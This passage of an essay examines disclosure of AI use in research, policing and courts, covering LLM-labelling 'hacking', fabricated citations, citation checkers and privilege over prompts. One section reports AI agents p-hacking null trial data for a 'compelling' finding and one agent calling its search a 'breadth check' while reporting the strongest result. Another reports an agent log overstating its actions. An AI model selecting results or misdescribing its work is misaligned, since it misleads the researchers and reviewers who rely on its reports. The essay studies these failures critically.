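Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, on 18 models with five to seven prompts each. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos are more right-wing than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where human labels showed none, missed a difference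 that the human labels showed, or reversed it.

A researcher who picked one model and prompt without looking at the results would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time with the best models and 50 per cent with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A researcher who chose after seeing the results could have reached a wrong conclusion for most hypotheses. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 98.1 per cent of the real differences, at least one combination missed the difference, and for 68.3 per cent at least one reversed its direction.

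Restricting the choice to the seven strongest models lowered the first figure to 69.7 per cent. A single attempt with one of those models gave a false positive about 27 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, at least 35 independent attempts would almost certainly have produced a false positive, whereas 69.7 per cent is roughly what four independent attempts would give. Rewording a prompt therefore adds less risk than the table suggests, but the risk from a single attempt is much higher than 5 per cent.

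A record of attempts lets readers correct for selection by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attempts, but this doesn't correct for bad labels. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human-labelled texts and none of the model's labels reduced false positives to around 10 per cent, although so small a sample misses many real differences. They want researchers to document every model and prompt they tried, and reviewers to be suspicious of a study that reports one combination without explaining the choice. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones probably label more accurately.

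### Agents that search on their own

The selection problem persists with better models because an agent can now choose among analyses itself. An author may type one prompt, report it honestly, and never know how many analyses the agent tried.

Gunsilius and colleagues created data for an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked AI models for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna 98 per cent. But when they ran GPT-6-Luna's code on fresh data with no effect, it gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time. That is about the rate expected of a sound test, so a referee could check every line of the final code and find nothing wrong.

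The log can show that an agent tried several analyses before choosing which one to report. In another test, GPT-6-Luna analyzed real survey data on immigration for a fictional think tank that wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and reported the one on unemployment because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Yet after the first regression, the agent had described running the others as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". That commentary would reassure a reader who had not also counted the regressions.

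Counting an agent's analyses by hand is often impractical. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, and 107 in one of them. The log of a longer project can contain thousands of steps, which no referee will read. Software can still search a log for something specific, such as every outcome the agent tested but did not report. Gunsilius and colleagues searched 24,542 agent sessions for mentions of the published studies behind their data, to see whether the agents had recognised the studies, and found no mentions.

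They also measure selection without reading the log. They draw many smaller samples from the data, run the reported analysis on each, and sort the samples into strong ones, where the result looks at least as strong as the original, and weak ones, where it looks weaker. Then they reset the agent, give it each sample with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. In the immigration case, it did so for 79 of 500 strong samples and 32 of 500 weak ones. They calculated that it was 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis for strong samples as for samples overall, so they multiplied the p-value of 0.0123 by 2.42. The result, about 0.03, still supports the finding, though less strongly.

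The corrected test took 1,000 reruns for a single p-value. It also misses more real effects. In a version of the trial with a true effect, a test planned in advance found it 79 per cent of the time, and the corrected test only 50 per cent. The method also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing any results. If the researcher reworded the prompt after a disappointing first answer, only their own record would show that.

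### A dossier or an account

Editors disagree about how much of this authors should report. At the panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing*, Paul Albert, co-editor of Statistics in Medicine, recommended that the audience member who could no longer reconstruct about a hundred interactions simply report that broad pattern. Minge Xie, a former editor of The American Statistician, agreed that editors need an account of the process and the part AI played in the method, but not an extensive record of prompts. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor of JAMA, considered the tool, version, prompts, dates and role in the research essential for evaluating and reproducing the work. Mark Glickman, who chaired the session, raised the problem of selection among models.

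An account in Xie's style could be enough to disclose selection if it included the number of attempts and the rule for choosing between them. "We tried four models and about 25 prompts, and kept the combination that agreed best with 200 human labels" describes a sensible procedure. If the sentence ended "kept the combination that showed the clearest difference between the parties", a statistician would not accept the results as evidence. Either disclosure takes one sentence, which is little more work than a flag naming the tool. Hswen's dossier would let someone check whether the sentence is true, which matters more when a drug or a law depends on the finding.

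The disclosure in the article about the panel is closer to what Xie prefers. OpenAI's Codex helped organise the themes and draft the text in August 2026, and the authors checked the attributed remarks against the transcript. The article doesn't include the prompts, but a reader who doubted a quotation would learn more from the recording than from the prompts.

### First drafts of police reports

Successive drafts show which passages a person accepted unchanged. Journals seldom ask for drafts, but California requires police to keep one. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs.

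Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, a police report written with AI must name the program and carry a fixed statement that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI used. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content and a certification that its author read and reviewed it for accuracy, but it does not require agencies to keep the draft.

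In a drink-driving case, the final police report might state that the driver stumbled while getting out of the car. A defence lawyer in Utah can't tell from the report whether the officer remembered this or the software supplied it, but a lawyer in California can ask for the draft. If the stumble appears there, the lawyer can ask how a program working from audio could have produced it, and whether the officer saw it or just left the sentence in. If the officer added it, it is at least the officer's own account. Comparing the two versions also shows what was deleted, such as a remark by the driver that he had a bad knee. The lawyer can then check the footage to see whether he said it.

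Unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody read it, since a good draft needs few corrections. The California law covers only the first draft, so later versions and the officer's instructions to the program may be lost. Under the law, a draft is also not an officer's statement, which makes it harder for a lawyer to present a contradiction between the draft and the final report as the officer changing their story. Keeping the draft also depends on the software. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to save its original drafts.

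### Do people find the errors?

A record helps only if someone can use it to find mistakes. Gu and colleagues watched 22 people at a large software company check data analyses, most of them containing an error, that an early version of ChatGPT's data tool had produced. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and open the original data and every intermediate table. In 41 of the 52 sessions, they started with the procedure, to find out what the AI had done. In 17 of the 31 cases where someone had noticed a possible error but not yet confirmed it, they turned to the data next.

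Reading the AI's explanation and looking through the data revealed different errors. Two analysts who read the explanation noticed that the AI had done the steps in the wrong order when counting flights. Another analyst looked through the product table and found a brand called "Nivea Men", which the AI had ignored when ranking Nivea products. Someone who followed only the steps would have needed to know about that brand already to notice the omission.

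The AI's procedure also misled some analysts. One used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched. Another at first doubted a wrong result but became more confident in it after comparing it with the AI's explanation and code. Both would have done better to work out the answer from the data first.

The tools have improved greatly since then, but later studies found similar habits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company, of an agent that browses the web and lists its steps with screenshots. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of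 a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared summaries of the record. Participants recognised wrong answers from the agent 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the gap may be partly due to chance or task difficulty. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

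The third study built the checklist into the full record. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed (77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary display). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. A long, orderly process disclosure may likewise make referees surer of a conclusion they have not tested.

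Seeing the AI's answer is part of what makes checking it difficult. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people just the evidence the AI had found was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without harming it when the AI was wrong. On claims the AI had got right, their accuracy was 79.3 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without help. So for some checks, the most useful part of a record may be the source material, without the model's reasoning. But some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants trusted a wrong answer because they could see support for it.

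Neither Gu and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had a comparison group that saw only the answer, so their studies can't show how much the record itself helped.

### Records that authors keep themselves

Even an automatic log can be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an agent's log showed that it had added three items to an online food order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log.

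Authors can also leave things out. A researcher could try eleven prompts in a personal account and a twelfth in a university account, then submit the complete, genuine history of the university account. An editor has no way to find the other eleven prompts, though a court might be able to obtain them from the AI company. Honest authors may leave gaps too because, as Glickman pointed out, they can struggle after repeated exchanges with a model to reconstruct where their own reasoning ended and the AI's help began. An account written from memory months later is therefore likely to be neater than the work was.

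Baumann and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publicly file their choice of models and prompts before the analysis. The registry, rather than the author, dates the plan, and readers can compare the plan with the paper. But labelling thousands of texts with a model is now cheap and quick, so a dishonest researcher could try every combination first and register the one they preferred. The registry would not show that the researcher had already seen the results.

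A record is more convincing when it contains something its author would rather have left out. Schwartz's ChatGPT history in *Mata* was believable partly because it showed him carelessly asking for "more cases". A log with no mistakes might reflect careful work, or someone might have edited the mistakes out. California's rule reduces that doubt by making the police agency, rather than the officer who wrote the report, responsible for the draft, although the agency also has an interest in reports that hold up in court.

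## How have AI-introduced errors been caught?

People usually catch an AI-introduced error by looking up a citation and failing to find the source. In court, the opposing lawyer, the judge or a clerk tends to do this, and in science it is often an outsider using a program that checks references in bulk. Disclosure of AI use seems to have led to almost none of these discoveries, although records produced afterwards have shown how several of the errors happened.

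### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known list of court cases involving AI-fabricated material. The list had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged, so it can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

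Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list on 12 October, when it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The overall count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) supports this explanation. It repeated a 2023 test in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol rarely produce fake citations.

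Progress in reducing fabricated citations has been uneven. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of fabricated case citations fell from around 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1.

### Who noticed?

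Charlotin's list has no column for who found the error, but smaller reviews give some indication. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. In all of them, the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified the inaccuracies. Thomson Reuters found 22 cases from one month in which courts or opposing parties had discovered non-existent citations.

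In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, opposing counsel reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, described in Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, both sides had filed fake citations, and the judge found them.

Opposing parties have a financial reason to check each other's citations. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. An opponent who misses the fakes may get nothing. In a California appeal cited in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated authorities but awarded the other side no money, because it had not alerted the court to them.

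Nobody seems to have counted how many discoveries of AI errors began with a disclosure, but the number appears to be small. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool, and Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. If a lawyer had named the tool in the original filing, the name would presumably be in the record. Some tools were also named only after the lawyer had been caught, as ChatGPT was in *Mata*.

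This evidence leaves out errors caught before filing. If a disclosure form reminds a lawyer to check the brief, and the lawyer removes a fake case, no court writes about it.

Courts also sometimes suspect AI when a person made the mistake. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a New Jersey brief had the usual signs of AI use, such as quotations attributed to the wrong cases and citations to law that had been invalid for decades. After months of conflicting affidavits and an evidentiary hearing, the judge concluded that a paralegal had drafted the brief and nobody had used generative AI (Above the Law, 2026). Looking up the citations exposes such errors whether a person or AI made them.

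Some people don't think of their AI use as something to disclose. In a case reported in November 2026, a senior English prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer during an internet search. A rule requiring disclosure of AI drafting would probably have missed this use.

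### Fabricated references in science

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for The Lancet and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

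Other estimates are far higher. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to scholarly databases. A real reference can fail to match if its title is misspelt or its source is obscure, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

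Zhao's team put the number of fabricated references in PubMed Central at 8,140 for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in the same archive over three years. The difference probably arises partly because Topaz's Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and a wholly invented paper has no identifier of its own. The Lancet figure is therefore the better count of confirmed cases, but Zhao's gives a better idea of the scale.

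At least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations that reviewers had missed, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

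Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 40 per cent of accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports more than 50 fabrications at ICLR 2026, some in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10. Nobody appears to have checked whether the papers with fake references were the ones with AI statements. Comparing two existing lists would show whether an AI statement is a useful place to start looking for fake references.

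Editorial checks remove only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a preprint server, get past its moderators. When they followed preprints from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, to publication in journals, 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained.

Even when someone complains, the correction can be slow. A paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a Nature article that doesn't exist, and the journal had not corrected the paper a year later (Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026)). Someone falsely credited with an article is likely to recognize the fake, but may never see the paper that cites it.

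In May 2026, the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an opinion piece by its own editors. The publisher retracted it because the editors could not explain its multiple fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). A saved draft history could have shown how those references got into the piece.

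### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Two law firms represented the plaintiff in this insurance case in Los Angeles. A lawyer at Ellis George used Google Gemini and two AI legal research tools to outline a brief, then sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

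Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, discovered the fake authorities when he tried to read them. He wrote in his May 2025 order that they had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him before he looked them up. He asked K&L Gates about two of them, and the firm removed those two but sent back a revised brief that still contained several other AI errors. Wilner then demanded sworn explanations, and the lawyers produced the outline. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

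Disclosing AI use on the brief would have added little, because Wilner was already looking up the cases. Wilner faulted the lawyer for passing on the outline without disclosing that AI had written it, and that disclosure might have prevented the whole episode. The outline also served as a small process record, since it showed that the bad citations were there before K&L Gates began drafting, which the finished brief could not have revealed.

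### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Jeff Hancock's expert declaration in a challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed when they looked for the articles. Hancock then explained that he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He had typed "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to add a reference later, and he believed the model had treated it as an instruction to supply one.

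Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025 and refused to accept a corrected version. If Hancock had told the attorney general's office that he had used AI, its lawyers would have had a reason to check the references before the other side did.

Hancock explained that he wrote the claims first and meant to add the references later, so a reader should ask whether he had a real source in mind for each claim. He said he did, and he offered real articles in support. A saved conversation with the AI would have been stronger evidence than his later account, but only reading the articles could show whether they supported his claims.

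### *Concord v. Anthropic*

Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations the company should hand over. An Anthropic data scientist filed a declaration about sample sizes that cited an article in The American Statistician. The publishers' lawyer checked with the journal and one of the supposed authors, then told the court that no such article existed.

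The article was real, however. A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, had found it and asked Claude to format the reference. Claude kept the right journal, year and link but changed the title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the errors. Judge Susan van Keulen struck the passage that relied on the citation in May 2025. She noted in her order that a standing order required lead counsel in the case to certify that they had personally verified AI-generated content, and that they had neither verified the content nor certified that they had.

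Many disclosure rules would not have covered this use. John Benjamins, for example, doesn't require authors to disclose that AI formatted their references. The prompt and reply would have shown that the AI was given the real article and returned a false title. With them, a reader could have distinguished a garbled reference from invented evidence in a minute, though clicking the link would have worked as well.

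### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the review from Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a legal scholar whose work he knew. He then found more invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

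Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and returned part of its fee. The new version disclosed that the team had used a tool based on GPT-4o. If the July version had included this disclosure, the department might have checked the references before publication, but readers still would not have known which passages to distrust.

Rudge observed that in places the corrected report replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggests the original claims were not based on any particular source. The firm said the corrections did not affect its recommendations. Without a record of how the team reached those recommendations, an outsider has to assess each one from scratch.

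According to Vaquill, an Oregon judge held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that deleting fake cases while leaving the statements of law they were cited to support did not correct the error. The penalties and fees in that case came to more than $110,000.

### Links and lookups

CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, has a lookup page that takes the reader to the case a citation refers to. Developers can also use the database to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

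Some lawyers want courts to build citation checks into filing. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes requiring every citation to link to an official source or a reputable database. New York's commercial courts have been able to require such links since 2020. A lawyer who tries to link a fake case will find nothing to link to, and the judge can open real cases directly from the filing.

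The model rule exempts people without a lawyer unless the judge orders otherwise. They account for 59 per cent of the American cases on Charlotin's list, so the rule would not cover most of those cases. The exemption is understandable because Westlaw and LexisNexis are expensive.

A second proposal, in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), would require lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite and have the court's software reject any brief with a copy missing. The article argues that a hallucinated case "would have no text" and so could never pass. But in *Mata*, when Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. To catch such fakes, the software would need to compare each copy with an independent database, which would make the filed copies largely unnecessary.

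### Automatic citation checking

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, tested how well AI can check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 summaries of cases that language models had written, most of them wrong. The errors were of five kinds:

- the case does not exist
- the name belongs to one case and the citation to another
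- the page number is wrong
- the quotation has altered words
- the case does not support the point

AI models, most of which had access to legal databases and the web, then looked for the errors. A model that flags everything will catch every error, so false alarms matter as much as misses. The table converts the published scores into rough numbers per 100 planted errors.

| System | Errors caught | False alarms |
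|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search | 58 | about 100 |
| GPT-5, with search | 84 | about 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 67 | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | about 20 |

GPT-5 with search would suit a clerk who has time to look into every flag, and Claude Code would suit a clerk who doesn't. A larger share of the flags would be false in practice than in the test, because about a quarter of the test's citations were wrong, far more than in an ordinary brief.

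GPT-5 caught 95 per cent of the altered quotations and 83 per cent of the cases that did not support the point they were cited for, but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbering, and better models won't fix that. Cases missing from the databases also cause false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener could not find, Gemini flagged 66 per cent as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent.

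The checker also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, according to the Princeton team's blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5 per cent of the excerpts, even though they had a median of only two citations. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000.

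Checking references in science also produces many false alarms. The computing education study confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated, so a journal that automatically rejected every unmatched reference would mostly punish authors for typos. Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is even less reliable. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 language models judged citations with an average accuracy of 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

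### Running code and checking proofs

Running an author's code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but not whether it handles the data correctly. A better test is to run it on invented data with a known answer. Suppose a script compares the average income of two groups of 500 people. The checker gives 450 people in group A an income of $50,000 and enters the other 50 as 999,996, the survey's code for "no answer". Everyone in group B earns $55,000. A correct script will report that group B earns $5,000 more. A script that treats 999,996 as an income will calculate an average of about $145,000 for group A and report that group A earns about $90,000 more.

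This test works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the script. But the checker needs the script, which authors often don't supply.

Mathematics has the strictest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small core program accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and results already proved. If the program accepts the whole proof, the theorem as written is true given those axioms, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how many attempts it took. Another reader can repeat the check and get the same result, which often isn't possible with a prompt.

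A person still has to check that the formal theorem means what the paper claims. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a different statement from the one they intended. A theorem's conditions can also be impossible to meet. For example, it is easy to prove that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, since no such number exists. The reader therefore needs to study the definitions and the statement, but can skip the proof, which is usually much longer. Lean can also list the assumptions a theorem depends on, which reveals any step left unproved.

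### Do disclosure rules fail to stop fabricated citations?

*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* concludes that "disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working". Its main evidence is a count of more than 1,500 cases in the United States by June 2026. That is probably the worldwide total, since Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases four months later. The article also argues that certification adds nothing to Rule 11, and that courts discover a missing disclosure only after the brief is filed.

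A rising count doesn't show that a rule failed. Suppose lawyers in a district file 2,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 10,000 the next, and a new rule cuts the share with a fake citation from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The number of briefs with a fake citation still rises from 20 to 50. Likewise, the fall in the count during 2026 doesn't show that the rules have started to work.

But growth in AI use may not explain the whole rise. From 2023 to 2025, the share of federal complaints that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-written grew about tenfold, while the lawyers' cases on Charlotin's list grew about fiftyfold. Judges may have become more willing to write about fake citations, and the fiftyfold figure is not very reliable because the list had only four such cases in 2023. Most American judges also have no disclosure rule, so many of the cases come from courts without one and are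 not evidence that disclosure rules fail.

Nobody seems to have run a fair test of disclosure rules, which would compare the same kind of brief in courts with and without one. The Northern District of Texas began requiring a first-page notice of AI use in September 2024, so researchers could run a citation checker on briefs from that district and its neighbours, before and after that date.

The argument is still fairly convincing for fabricated citations. Few people comply with disclosure rules, the lawyers in *Concord* did not file the required certification, and looking up a case takes less effort than deciding whether a flag deserves suspicion. The argument is much weaker as a claim about disclosure "of all kinds", because the article tests it only on the error that is easiest to find without disclosure.

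### Errors that the finished text hides

As models invent fewer cases, the remaining errors are harder to see because they can look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

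Readers can catch a misread source only by opening it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but did not fix what the brief got wrong about the decisions. The cases were all real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the errors. The court fined the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, $2,500. Medicine has the same problem. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabricated citations from real ones that do not support the claim, and either can distort a clinical guideline.

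If a lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases and it omits the leading decision on the other side, every citation in the brief may be correct, so checking them won't reveal the omission. The opposing lawyer will probably find that decision, but a scientific paper that overlooks a contrary study may have no opponent looking for it. Disclosing that AI was used would at least prompt a referee to search again, and the saved search terms would show whether the author had looked for contrary evidence.

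Readers can't detect biased classification from a paper's text either. A paper that used GPT-4o's labels for the German survey would report a plausible percentage of people who joined for "no reason", even though the model had missed more than half of those answers.

Someone checking a witness statement has even less to go on. Suppose a witness says "I think the light was amber, but I was looking at my phone", and an AI tool tidies this into "The light was amber." The new sentence is grammatical and plausible, and it has no citation to check. A disclosure that AI was used might prompt the other side's lawyer to ask how the statement was prepared, and the original notes would show what the witness said. If nobody kept them, the lawyer can only question the witness, who may by then remember the tidier version.

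| Error | What a flag adds | What a process record adds | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case or paper | Very little | How it got in | Look it up |
| Real source with wrong title or authors | Very little | Whether the model changed them | Follow the link |
| Altered quotation | Very little | Whether the model or a person altered it | Search the source for the words |
| Source that does not support the claim | A reason to read it | Whether the author or model had the full text | Read the source |
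| Overturned decision | Very little | Whether anyone checked its status | A citator, which tracks later rulings |
| Missed precedent or study | A reason to search again | The search terms | A separate search |
| Biased classification | A reason to ask for validation | The prompt, version and any human comparison | Human labels for a sample |
| Witness's words reshaped | A reason to question the witness | The change from notes to statement | The recording, if one exists |
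| Bug in code | Very little | Which tests the author ran | Data with a known answer |
| Result picked from many attempts | Nothing about the number of attempts | The number, if the record is complete | The same analysis on new data |
| Faulty step in a proof | Nothing | Nothing the reader needs | A proof assistant |

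## What does process disclosure cost, and who pays?

Writing up the process takes time, but the larger burden usually comes from revealing what the prompts contain. A session log that shows how a fake case got into a brief also shows everything else the lawyer typed. Much of that burden falls on clients and patients, who had no say in the use of AI.

### Privilege and work product

American courts protect a lawyer's preparation in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers conversations between a client and a lawyer that they meant to keep confidential, did keep confidential, and had for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff gave this usual test in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Work-product protection covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes and drafts, even if they never send it to anyone.

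An opponent with a strong need can sometimes get fact work product, such as a lawyer's measurements of a crash site that builders have since cleared. Opinion work product, which records a lawyer's impressions and theories, is almost impossible to get.

A lawyer's prompt often contains both facts about the case and the lawyer's strategy. For example, a lawyer might type, "Our driver had two beers before the crash. Assume the blood test comes in, and argue that the other driver's speeding caused it anyway." Disclosing that prompt would reveal a damaging fact, a prediction about the evidence and the planned defence. The next ten prompts might show which other defences the lawyer tried and abandoned.

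The leading ruling on lawyers' prompts is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which writers claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including tests that did not support the claims. Magistrate Judge Illman ordered the lawyers to hand them over because the prompts and outputs were fact work product, and the lawyers had given up protection for all of them by using some. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), he also rejected the idea that OpenAI could run its own tests, because nobody could replicate the originals without the exact prompts and account settings.

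Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) reports that she held the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and therefore opinion work product. She also found that using some tests in the complaint did not waive protection for the others, and that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the court was also unpersuaded by Anthropic's argument that the music publishers' undisclosed prompts had no protection.

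These rulings protect clients, but they prevent an opponent from correcting for selective reporting. If a complaint describes five tests in which ChatGPT summarised a book accurately, the reader can't tell whether the lawyers ran five tests or fifty. The opponent can run new tests, but the model may have changed since.

### Clients and litigants who use AI themselves

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the documents with them. FBI agents seized the documents when they arrested him, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

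Rakoff found that neither protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed and pass it to third parties. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. Rakoff left open whether a client who used Claude on a lawyer's instructions would be protected.

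On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the law firm Proskauer reports. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to work on the case. The court treated this use as the plaintiff's own analysis. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that people give up work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. By that reasoning, people keep the protection when they type material into ChatGPT.

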